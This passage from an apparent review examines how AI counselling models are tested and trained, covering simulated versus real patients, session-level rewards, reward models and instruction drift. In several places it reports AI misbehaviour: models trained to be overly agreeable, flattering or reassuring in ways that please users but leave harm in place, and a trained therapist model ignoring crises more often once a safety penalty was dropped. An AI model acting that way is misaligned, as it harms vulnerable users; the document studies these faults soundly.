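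When Chai and colleagues removed the counsellor's steps for repairing ruptures, its average rating for CBT skills fell from 4.84 to 4.22 out of 6. A test without ruptures therefore leaves out a skill that can distinguish good counsellors from mediocre ones.

The counsellor detected 57 of 59 major ruptures within two of its turns, but Chai and colleagues warn against expecting the same rate with real clients. ALLY's clients show strain through a fixed set of signs, while a real client like Lena may hide it, staying polite to the end and then never opening the app again.

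### Which way would these differences bias a test?

| Unrealistic feature | Likely effect on the model's score |
|---|---|
| Patients accept suggestions and feel better within a few messages | Too high, because almost any plan seems to work |
| Patients write long, clear messages | Too high, because they volunteer what the model should have asked about |
| Patients almost never withdraw or object | Too high, because the model never has to repair the relationship |
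| Patients resemble one another | Too certain, because 50 similar patients provide less evidence than 50 different ones |
| Patients settle the problem early, but the test continues | Too low, as may have happened in MindEval's 40-turn test |
| Users have instructions to keep pressing for something harmful | Too low on safety, compared with ordinary use |

Most of these effects would make the model look better than it is. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that overly cooperative simulated users can inflate a system's scores. The size of the effect in therapy tests is unknown, because none of these three studies had the same counselling model talk to both simulated and human clients.

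Simulated patients may also inflate scores for warmth and understanding more than scores for agenda and homework. A patient who writes 200 clear words makes it easy to show understanding, but the model still has to set homework without a prompt. If so, the higher scores for warmth and understanding would fall further with real people, and the gap between the two groups of skills could be smaller than tests with simulated patients suggest.

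### ARC: 473 sessions with older adults

Few studies so far have involved real participants. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a review from August 2026, found only ten studies of models used to support treatment. Five of those used written case descriptions, and four followed people forward in time.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, by Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), is one of the most detailed studies of what a model delivers to real people. They tested ARC, a voice assistant for older adults built on GPT-4o Realtime, a speech model from December 2024. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 spoke to it at home twice a day over three days. The 473 sessions averaged 19.4 turns, counting both speakers, and lasted about six minutes.

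ARC ran six types of session. Two were check-ins, in which it only asked about mood or memory. In the other four, people learned memory strategies, talked about the past, worked on their social life, or worked on their physical habits. The social and physical sessions combined behavioural activation with MI, so ARC had to draw out the person's own reasons for change and help them plan a small, realistic step.

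The researchers listed the parts that each type of session required. Some were structural, and others, which they call evidence-based components, were techniques from the therapies the session was based on. Coverage is the share of required parts that ARC delivered. If a session required five techniques and ARC used three, its coverage was 60%.

They also labelled as drift any reply that departed from the session's goal or method. For example, coping advice counted as drift in a check-in, because check-ins were for assessment only. A session could therefore lose marks for what ARC left out, what it wrongly added, or both.

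Three people coded 60 sessions to develop the rules, and GPT-5.4-mini then applied them to the rest. To check the model's coding, a researcher who had not seen its labels coded 12 new sessions, and the first author helped settle the final labels. The model agreed fairly well with those final labels on coverage, with intraclass correlations of 0.82 for structure and 0.74 for evidence-based components.

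| Session | Structure covered | Evidence-based components covered | Replies labelled as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory check-in | 94.8% | 92.2% | 11.5% |
| Mental health check-in | 94.3% | 90.9% | 7.9% |
| Talking about the past | 89.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| Memory strategies | 68.1% | 80.4% | 11.4% |
| Social life | 72.6% | 59.0% | 5.2% |
| Physical habits | 69.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% |

ARC did well when its job was to ask questions and much worse when it had to help someone change. CARE-Bench found a similar weakness using simulated clients, with counsellors scoring lowest on helping the client change. ARC's users were real people, so the way simulated clients behave cannot explain its weakness.

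Omission and drift were separate problems in the real sessions on social life, as well as in invented examples. About one reply in 20 drifted, but ARC delivered only 59% of the required components. A person listening to such a session might not notice anything wrong. Viranda and colleagues likewise conclude that a coherent conversation doesn't guarantee a complete intervention.

### When did ARC drift?

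GPT-5.4-mini labelled 455 of 4,338 replies (10.5%) as drift. Nearly two thirds of the sessions contained no drift. In five of the six session types, drift was less common early on than later. The rise was clearest in sessions on physical habits, from 3% of replies in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through (95% confidence interval 25% to 50%).

The apparent deterioration may reflect a change in the task, since later in the session ARC had to turn a conversation about someone's habits into a plan. The researchers did not formally test the change over time. ARC is also unlikely to have been running out of context window, because the sessions were so short.

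The drift labels are less reliable than the coverage scores. In the 12-session check, the model flagged 15 of the 30 drifting replies that people found, with no false positives. The intraclass correlation for drift was 0.67 in that check and 0.22 on another 36 sessions. If the model missed half the drift everywhere, the true rate would be about 21%, double the 10.5% it measured overall. But on those 36 sessions its average rate was slightly higher than the human one, so 10.5% might be about right. Viranda and colleagues treat all the drift results as exploratory.

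### People liked incomplete sessions

ARC's users didn't seem bothered by the missing parts. They rated its usefulness between 3.63 and 3.93 out of 5, depending on the day, and their intention to use it between 3.74 and 3.83. They also felt it tailored the conversation to their health, abilities and preferences, with average ratings of 3.79 to 3.97.

The transcripts give less support to that last impression. The researchers measured how similar ARC's replies were in meaning to each person's own profile and to other participants' profiles on the same subject. The replies were closer to the person's own profile, but only very slightly (effect size 0.08, where 0.2 is usually considered small). ARC may have adapted its pace or tone in ways this measure misses. People can also feel understood when someone responds sensibly to what they have just said, without using anything from an earlier session.

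The ratings probably lean positive because they come only from people who completed all three days. Of the 98 people who enrolled, 18 are not in the results, most of them because they withdrew or missed part of the study. Still, a developer relying on satisfaction scores would have had little reason to suspect that the sessions on physical habits lacked almost half of their required techniques.

ARC's users were also not typical therapy patients. Most had few symptoms, although 22.5% reached the screening cutoff for depression. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

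### Sixty-five students and a chatbot

The sessions in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, were closer to Lena's. The researchers invited 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry, perfectionism or anxiety about presentations, to one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. According to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, the students and chatbot exchanged an average of 49 messages. A second model tracked the time and moved the chatbot from one phase of the session to the next.

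Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on a standard 66-point CBT competence scale. A score of 40 counts as competent, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in earlier studies.

How the chatbot compares with people depends on which of those studies one chooses:

| Human studies | Number | Chatbot's difference from the therapists (d) |
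|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.296 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.083, not statistically significant |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.516 |

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and a negative number means the chatbot scored lower. The chatbot matched the therapists in the best studies and beat those in the middle group, so its overall deficit must come from the remaining six studies. The comparison with humans therefore depends heavily on which studies are included. The number of sessions below the threshold is more useful because it doesn't depend on those studies. More than half of the students received a session that raters considered less than competent.

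The chatbot scored higher than the human practitioners on general skills, such as empathy and collaboration. It was weaker at identifying important beliefs, guiding students to their own conclusions and adapting techniques to the individual. We would roughly expect this if skills that show up in a single reply carry over better than those that depend on the whole session. However, two of the small models in Bedi and colleagues' study beat the therapists at guiding people to their own conclusions, which doesn't quite fit this explanation.

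The second model may explain why most of the chatbot's difficulties were not about structure. It could signal when it was time for an exercise, but the chatbot still had to choose one that suited the student. A generic breathing exercise would give Lena homework but no practice at speaking.

The raters knew they were reading a chatbot's sessions, and the scale was designed for recordings in which raters can hear the therapist. The students were also less distressed than many people in therapy. Because the human scores came from other studies, with other clients and raters, Herbener warns against concluding that the chatbot and the therapists are equally competent.

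### Do people get better?

Herbener also distinguishes skill in delivering therapy from effectiveness. To find out whether people improve, researchers have to measure their symptoms before and after therapy.

Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on simulated CBT dialogues developed by experts. The 210 participants reported significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the others on a waiting list, and symptoms fell more in the group with access. This is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can help. But a comparison with a waiting list can't show which part of the conversations helped, or whether people with better sessions improved more.

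Limbic, a company that sells AI for mental health care, has studied both skill and outcomes. Its Limbic Layer adds clinical reasoning to a general model. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) includes a controlled study in which 227 people had a live session with a general model, with the same model plus the layer, or with a licensed CBT therapist. The general models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

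Models with the layer scored 43% higher on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale than the same models without it, and also higher than the therapists. But the participants' own ratings showed no significant difference between the AI and the therapists. As with ARC, users did not notice a difference that showed up on the clinical measure, though this time the difference was in the AI's favor.

The second part covers 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users of Limbic's app, or just over two per person. Over about ten weeks, 52% of users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The recovery figures seem to come from a much smaller group, since *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), a blog post about the study, mentions roughly 800 users when discussing outcomes.

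Nobody assigned these users to high or low exposure. The layer is more active in structured sessions than in open conversation. People with more energy or motivation may do more structured sessions, and they would be more likely to recover anyway. Some users were also seeing a human therapist, which could have contributed to their recovery.

Limbic employs leading members of the research team and benefits commercially from the result. Therapist Brief's *When AI Meets CBT* therefore calls for independent replication, and notes that the study does not compare outcomes with standard therapy. The first part of the result is fairly convincing despite the company's interest, because the ratings were blind. The recovery figures would be weaker evidence even if an independent team had produced them, because of how users came to have more or less exposure.

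### Does any conversation score predict improvement?

A score for a whole conversation is most valuable if people with higher-scoring sessions later improve more. None of the studies described here has shown this for a language model. ARC has detailed scores but no health outcomes, and the 65 students had only one session each. The Therabot trial measured outcomes, but it mainly compared people given the chatbot with people waiting for it.

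Limbic comes closest to linking clinical quality with recovery. Greater exposure to its layer was associated with higher ratings of clinical quality and with more recovery, but this doesn't show that quality and recovery were associated with each other. If exposure had a correlation of 0.5 with each, the correlation between quality and recovery could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The company would have to compare the two directly.

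Research on human therapy gives some reason to expect a connection between a model's therapy skills and patients' outcomes. Flückiger and colleagues found that clients who had a stronger alliance with their therapist tended to do somewhat better. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a report on a randomised trial, describes working with CBT material between sessions, often as homework, as a key predictor of better outcomes. A model that never sets homework gives patients less to work on between sessions. But a score for setting homework doesn't measure whether patients do it, and they may respond differently to a task from a chatbot than to one from a therapist who will ask about it next week.

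A useful study would follow several hundred people through a course of sessions and measure their symptoms at the start and the end. Raters who didn't know the outcomes would score every reply, and other raters would score each session on agenda, progress and homework. The researchers could then test which scores better predicted improvement among people who started with similar symptoms. If the average reply score predicted improvement as well as the session scores did, Lena's missing practice task would matter less than CBT theory suggests. Limbic already has transcripts, quality ratings and recovery data for some of its users, so it could run a first version of this comparison without recruiting anyone.

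## Does training on one reply at a time cause the gap?

Counselling models have mostly been better at showing sympathy than at helping someone change, both with simulated clients and with real people. One possible cause is that developers often train a model on single answers to single messages, or score its replies one at a time. Neither method takes account of what the person does next, so the model could learn to write replies that look excellent but don't help the person change.

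The experiments so far only partly support this explanation. Training on whole conversations helps a great deal, but clearer instructions and better scoring of each reply also help.

### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. In the simplest version, each example pairs a question from a distressed person with a counsellor's answer, and the training makes the model more likely to give that answer. The same method works on conversations. If hₜ is everything up to the person's latest message and rₜ is the counsellor's next reply, the training maximises the average over all examples of

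log π(rₜ | hₜ)

where π is again the model's probability for that reply. The formula doesn't include the person's response to rₜ.

Developers also train models on preferences. Raters choose between two replies to the same message, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new replies. The chat model then learns to write replies that score well.

Scores for single replies can be used to improve those replies. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model to rate one reply to one message on seven qualities. Other models then used its ratings to revise 267 replies. A clinician who didn't know which version was which gave the originals an average of 4.26 out of 5 and the revisions 4.69. Guidance remained the weakest quality, at 4.17. The clinician rated only single replies,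 so we can't tell whether a conversation made of such replies would be better too.

The alternative is to reward a reply for what follows it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, a method for training models in emotional support, use the standard formula for this. If vₜ is the score of reply t, the value of that reply is

Vₜ = vₜ + γvₜ₊₁ + γ²vₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the conversation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. With γ at 0, only the current reply matters.

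Suppose Lena has just said she sleeps four or five hours a night. The model could give her advice about sleep, which a rater scores 5. Or it could ask whether she wants to talk about sleep or go back to the presentation, which scores only 3 because it gives her no help yet. After the advice, the session loses focus and the next four replies score 2 each, compared with 4 each after the question.

| | This reply | Next four replies | Total with γ = 1 |
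|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about sleep | 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 13 |
| Question about what to work on | 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 19 |

Training on single replies rewards the advice two points more than the question, but training on the total rewards the question six points more. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Zhang and colleagues use, the totals are 12.0 for the advice and 17.1 for the question. The question has the higher total as long as the discount factor, γ, is above about 0.52.

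*CollabLLM* (2025) applies this idea to general assistants. It simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the model for the reply's estimated effect on the whole conversation, so a clarifying question can receive a higher reward than an immediate answer.

But including later scores in training helps only if those scores fall when the session drifts. In Lena's original session they stayed at 4 or 5 until the end, so adding them up would not have trained the model to return to her presentation.

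Training on the next reply can still teach a model to give replies that help later in the conversation. A good therapist may ask a client a question because it will help ten minutes later. A model that learns to copy the therapist will ask it too, without predicting how the conversation will go. So how well the model's replies serve the later conversation depends partly on whose replies it copies, or on what the raters value.

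### Reassurance, early advice and agreement

Three common faults of counselling models fit the example, because a rater who sees only one reply sees the benefit but not the harm. Reassurance brings relief now but can make the problem worse, as with the OCD user and the door handle. Early advice looks more helpful than a question, even when the client hasn't yet said enough to identify the problem. Agreeing with a client pleases the client and avoids an awkward reply, but it may leave a harmful belief in place.

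Some evidence suggests that training produces the third fault. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is close to the explanation above, but it is one company's account of one update rather than an experiment.

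Anthropic's results suggest that training models to disagree with users more is a simpler remedy than scoring whole conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, was better than Opus 4.5 at correcting course after agreeing too much. A rater can penalise flattery in a single reply, but cases like the sixth reassurance are harder, since that reply is harmful only because of the five before it.

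In Graf and colleagues' experiment in general chat, training on single messages narrowed the gap, which is also a reason to be cautious about treating such training as the cause.

### Turning single answers into dialogues

Real therapy transcripts are private, but public forums contain many questions with written answers. In *SMILE*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to turn this single-turn material into conversations. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite question-and-answer pairs from a Chinese mental-health forum as dialogues with at least ten exchanges each. They then trained the counselling model MeChat on the 55,165 dialogues that remained after filtering.

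The rewriting changed the format of the data but not the training objective. Qiu and colleagues cut each dialogue into pieces ending with a supporter message and trained the model to predict that message from what came before it, using the next-reply formula above.

The dialogues also kept some features of the forum. The person asking had described the whole problem at once, and the person answering had read all of it before replying. A dialogue made from the two posts therefore contains little real discovery, and the client has no independent reaction to the advice. The supporter also sends more messages than the client, an average of 20.7 to 12.6. In the 50 real counselling sessions that Qiu and colleagues collected for testing, the two sides wrote almost equally often (30.8 and 31.2).

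MeChat improved at writing the next reply. Qiu and colleagues took 100 points from the real sessions and asked three professional counsellors to choose between replies. A majority preferred MeChat's reply to the human counsellor's in 36% of cases, which is respectable for a small model. But the study didn't have MeChat conduct a session. MeChat came last in CARE-Bench's live test, which fits the idea that next-reply training on reworked single answers doesn't prepare a model for live conversation, though the models in that test also differed in other ways.

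### Can reward models recognise a harmful reply?

Preference training can only be as good as the reward model that supplies the scores. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 reward models, including general models acting as judges, on 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. Some cases came from textbooks and the American Psychological Association, and others were synthetic.

At each test point, the reward model gets a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest messages. It must then rank the original counsellor's reply above replies that language models wrote to be subtly harmful. The harmful replies cover 21 kinds of bad experience that clients have reported in therapy, such as losing hope or having a therapist who judges them or doesn't listen. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 of the pairs, and at least two of them preferred the counsellor's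 reply in 96% of those pairs.

In one version of the test, the reward model compares the counsellor's reply with one harmful reply, and the best model scored 86.46%. In the other, it has to pick the counsellor's reply out of five, and the best model scored 73.44%. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the second version's lower scores that comparing pairs may overestimate how well reward models reflect good counselling.

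However, choosing from five replies is harder than choosing from two. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time with five and 50% with two. To pick the right reply out of five, a reward model has to rank it above four others. If it has an 86.46% chance each time and the comparisons are independent, it will succeed 0.8646⁴, or about 56%, of the time. The actual model reached 67%.

| Reward model | One against one | Expected with five replies, if comparisons are independent | Actual with five replies |
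|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 56% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78.0% | 37% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 49% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.1% | 18% | 40.0% |

All 16 models did better than this calculation predicts. The comparisons aren't really independent, because a counsellor's reply that is clearly good will beat all four alternatives. But the fall from 86% to 67% isn't evidence of any special weakness in long therapy.

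The results by session don't show one either. The top model's average accuracy across the two versions rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones. With five replies to choose from, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% in the first session and between 58.9% and 68.5% in the last three. Some models did get worse in the middle and later sessions, but the length of the therapy may not be the cause, because the task also changes from gathering information to changing beliefs.

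The type of reply seems to matter more. Six of the best reward models averaged only about 65% to 66% on replies that set goals, set an agenda or reviewed the past week, but over 76% on replies about homework. If developers used these models' scores to train a counselling model, the training signal would be least reliable for replies that set the direction of a session.

High accuracy on the homework test items wouldn't necessarily have helped Lena, because in those items the counsellor has already decided that it is time to set homework. *PRMB* gives reward models far more context than a single message, but they still choose between single replies.

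### Rewarding the whole session

If training on single replies causes the gap, training on whole sessions should narrow it. In TherapyGym, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on whole sessions. Its initial instructions were only to act as a professional online CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise.

During training, the model had four conversations with each simulated patient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each complete conversation on nine CBT skills, including agenda and homework, and deducted points for safety failures such as ignoring a crisis. The training made the model more likely to give the replies it had given in conversations that scored higher than the others with the same patient. Training used 17,920 conversations and cost an estimated $700.

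The large rise in the clinicians' ratings, described earlier, matters because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the training scores and was also the main automatic grader. Huang and colleagues made several more checks, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Who rated the conversations | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training judge | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.76 |
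| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| An outside clinician (20 sessions) | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The model's gains therefore extended beyond a single judge. It also improved with two patient simulators that were not used in training. Guided discovery, which was left out of the reward because the clinicians agreed too little on it, rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with one simulator and from 0.04 to 0.73 with the other. However, all the patients were language models.

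To learn more about the cause, Huang and colleagues compared this training with three other ways of improving the same model. The first was ordinary next-reply training on transcripts of human CBT. The second had the untrained model talk to each patient four times, then trained it to prefer the best whole conversation to the worst. The third left the model as it was and used the judge's feedback to rewrite its instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the results on all 11 skills of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale.

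| Method | All skills | Understanding | Agenda | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Next-reply training | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Preferences between whole conversations | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten instructions | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Session scores during live practice | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Next-reply training made the model worse, even at understanding, which a model can show in a single reply. This seems to support the suspicion that training on one reply at a time causes the gap. But the decline may instead come from the source of the training data, because next-reply training used transcripts from human therapists, while the other methods used conversations generated by language models.

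The preference method is harder to reconcile with the theory. It used whole-conversation scores from the same judge, and almost as many scored conversations as live practice, yet the agenda and homework scores hardly changed. One likely reason is that the pairs came from the untrained model, which almost never set an agenda or homework. The model can't learn to set homework from a pair in which neither conversation includes it. In live practice, the model keeps having new conversations as it improves, so a rare success can become more common.

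Rewriting the instructions achieved about two thirds of the improvement without any training. On homework, it did twice as well as live practice. Qwen3-4B could evidently already set homework, but its original instructions hadn't mentioned it. Much of the gap in this case came from the developers' instructions rather than from a habit fixed by earlier training.

The comparison doesn't include a model trained in live conversations but scored on single replies, so it can't show how much of the gain came from scoring the whole session. It also can't show what caused the original weakness, because a change in training can correct a weakness that the earlier training didn't cause.

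Scoring whole sessions also has risks, because the model improves only at what the score includes. When Huang and colleagues removed the deduction for safety failures, the average failure rate was 43%, slightly higher than the untrained model's 38%. With the deduction, it was 13%. The judge's rating for CBT skills improved in both cases.

### Rewarding progress

TherapyGym gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. If a client leaves with a practice task, the training rewards the greeting as much as the reply that set the task. Zhang and colleagues designed MICA to give each reply its own share of the credit.

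MICA uses a simulated user with three kinds of need: to feel understood, to feel comforted, and to feel able to act. A judge updates these needs after every reply. If x, y and z are the amounts still unmet, the user's distance from being fully supported is

φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and a reply's score is the distance before it minus the distance after it. Suppose the unmet needs are 3, 4 and 0, so the distance is 5. If a reply reduces the first need to 0, the distance falls to 4 and the reply earns 1 point. A kind reply that changes nothing earns 0.

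Without discounting, these scores add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. So a model can't raise its total by prolonging the conversation with pleasant replies, as it could if every warm message earned 4 or 5 points.

During training, MICA evaluates each reply by giving equal weight to its immediate score and the discounted scores that follow. Qwen3-235B played the users and supplied the scores. For the final test, Zhang and colleagues used EMPA, a set of 30 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and does the grading. A different model therefore graded the results, but it used the same three-part scale, and the two models' scores on that scale tend to agree.

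The gains were large, especially for small models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 15.7 to 58.2, and the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 68.9 to 84.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself scored 90.7.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that used only one part of the reward, and versions that gave every reply the credit for the whole conversation, much as TherapyGym does:

| What the training rewarded | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
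|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| Total progress, with equal credit for every reply | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| Immediate progress only | 50.8 | 38.5 |
| Later progress as well, without separate credit for immediate progress | 54.5 | 36.1 |
| Both parts (MICA) | 58.2 | 41.5 |

The versions rewarded only for immediate progress achieved more than 80% of MICA's gain and did better than those rewarded for the whole conversation. This counts against the theory that scoring one reply at a time causes the gap. Looking ahead did help, since the full method performed best for both models, but it added much less than the immediate scores did.

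Changing what the reward measured made a bigger difference. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues rewarded each reply according to how well supported the user was after it, regardless of how much the reply had contributed. The model scored 18.2, compared with 38.5 when they rewarded the change in how well supported the user was from before the reply to after it. Under the first rule, a poor reply late in a successful conversation can get a higher reward than an excellent reply at the start of a difficult one.

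Even the version that scored only immediate progress differed from ordinary single-turn training, because the model learned in live conversations and had to deal with the results of its earlier replies. The judge also kept track of the user's needs from one reply to the next. MICA therefore suggests that scoring one reply at a time can work well if the score measures progress and the model practises in live conversations, but it doesn't support training on isolated questions and answers.

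The results also show that skill in conversation can improve without much change on single-turn tasks. Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.5 points on EMPA, but its accuracy on EmoBench, a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding, rose only from 51.5% to 54.2%. Therapy research still lacks an experiment that tests the reverse, how training on single replies affects conversations.

EMPA measures emotional support, which is only part of therapy. In an example that Zhang and colleagues published, a user is delighted to have finally learned to parallel park. The trained model repeatedly praises her and tells her how much she has grown, and the judge gives 11 of the first 12 replies the same positive score. That may be a good way to respond to happy news. But a model with the same habit could give Lena a dozen warm replies about her courage, each scored as progress, without asking her to practise her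 presentation.

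## Do models forget the goal of a session, or never plan for it?

Lena's session ended without the practice task that she and the model had agreed on at the start. The agreement may have lost its influence as messages about sleep and her boss accumulated, or the model may never have tracked the session's progress and just answered each message as it came. A reminder should help if the goal fades, but a model without a plan needs something to track the session and choose the next step.

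Sometimes the model never had the goal, though both explanations assume it did. In TherapyGym, a small model assigned far more homework when given better instructions.

### How an instruction can lose influence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it uses a mechanism called attention to give every earlier token a weight, and tokens with more weight have more effect on what comes next. A model computes many sets of weights at once, and the weights in each set add up to 1, so weight given to new messages leaves less for the instructions.

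Suppose the instructions are 200 tokens long, the conversation is n tokens long, and each instruction token gets k times the weight of a conversation token. The instructions' share of the attention is then

200k / (200k + n)

If all tokens count equally (k = 1), this share falls from 50% when the conversation is 200 tokens long to 10% at 1,800 tokens. If k = 4, it falls from 80% to 31%. Real models distribute attention less uniformly. They can learn to pick out one relevant sentence from a long text, and a small share of attention may be enough to keep them following a rule.

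Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Li's team suggested that the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, receives less attention as the conversation grows. To counter this, they reserved a minimum share of attention for the prompt.

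*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a more recent test of the same idea. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, was told to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. It stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of conversations, and in 84% to 91% with extra attention to the instructions. There were only 32 conversations per condition, so these differences could be due to chance. In a separate test with long single answers, the extra attention also raised the share of answers that ended up discussing the instruction itself from 19% to at least 56%.

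### Falling compliance over 50 messages

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models kept following instructions over much longer conversations. It used 1,446 instructions that people had given to chatbots, such as to avoid pronouns or make every answer snarky. Eleven models took part in simulated conversations with 50 user messages each, and a model judge checked every reply against the instructions in force at that point.

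| How the instructions arrived | Average fall in accuracy, first reply to 50th |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| Added or replaced at random points | 27% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one instruction at a time or a random mixture. It lost 25% with three instructions from the start and 40% when instructions accumulated.

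When a new instruction replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to about its starting level, even 40 messages into the conversation. The models could still follow a recent instruction that late, which is good evidence for fading and makes it unlikely that accuracy had dropped because later questions were harder. But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than after the first instruction, so the length of the conversation probably mattered too.

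However, a rule about pronouns applies to every reply, while Lena's practice task is due once, near the end. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) is closer to her case because it draws on research into prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Three models had to follow a formatting instruction while also doing another task. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and it fell most for instructions about the end of the answer. Making the instruction more prominent and adding a reminder restored compliance to 90–100%. These were all single answers, so a competing task can make a model miss an instruction even without a long conversation. In a therapeutic dialogue, the competing task might be comforting someone who can't sleep.

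### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A model may fail to follow an instruction it can still repeat. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested how often this happens. In each conversation, the user set a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked related questions that made the rule awkward to follow. At five points between turn 3 and turn 12, the researchers split the conversation into two copies. The model answered the next question in one copy and was asked to state the rule in the other, so that the question about the rule couldn't act as a reminder.

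Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 875 answers. About 79 failed because they broke the rule or didn't properly answer the question. In 88.6% of these failures, the model could still state the rule. More than half of the failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but when that model is excluded, the rule could still be stated in 84.4% of failures.

So the models could usually still recall the rule. It might still have lost influence, since a direct question about a rule draws attention back to it and an ordinary question doesn't. But conversation length made little difference over this range, with models succeeding 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12.

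This matters for how developers test counselling models. If they stopped Lena's session halfway and asked the model for the session's goal, it might well answer correctly and then go straight back to discussing her boss.

### When and how to remind a model

Reminders are the obvious way to counter fading. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds, including repeating the instructions and summarising the conversation. Leins and colleagues report that the study's methods improved compliance by up to 79%.

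Leins and colleagues then compared different reminders, using models that played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four model judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The study used 1,200 conversations and four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

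Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Roughly 8 of those 20 points had gone by the second rating, after eight turns. The reminders began after that and slowed the rest of the decline:

| Reminder | At fixed times | When the score had changed too much |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its role | 22% | 27% |
| The full description of the role | 35% | 38% |
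| A specific correction written by another model | Not tested | 87% |

Watching for drift before giving a reminder had no clear advantage over giving reminders on a fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered much more. For the specific correction, the second model compared the student's recent behaviour with the intended behaviour and wrote two to four sentences about what to do differently in the current situation.

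If the description had only faded, repeating all of it should have worked nearly as well as the correction. The difference suggests that the models also had trouble turning a general description into behaviour that fitted the moment. A counselling model could have the same trouble, because the goal "work on presentations" doesn't specify what to ask when Lena mentions a sleepless night.

The difference may have other causes. Each reminder applied to only one reply, so most replies came without one, although five scheduled reminders worked only slightly better than three. The correction also drew on the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, which gave it an advantage. And some of the decline may not have been drift, because a student who has already told a friend about losing focus in class has less reason to bring it up again.

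### Character drift

Developers also train models to play a default character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from Anthropic, examined how three open models move away from that character.

They recorded each model's activations while it answered questions as its default character and while it played 275 other roles, such as consultant and ghost. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default character to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

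The models then talked to simulated users for up to 15 turns. They stayed near their default character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The details of this pattern don't fit fading, although it looks similar. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis (it explained 53% to 77% of the variation), but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (10%). A reply's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just written, especially if it was emotional, and less on the model's earlier position. The models also had no system prompt, so no instruction could fade. The earlier conversation still had some influence, because it shaped what the user wrote.

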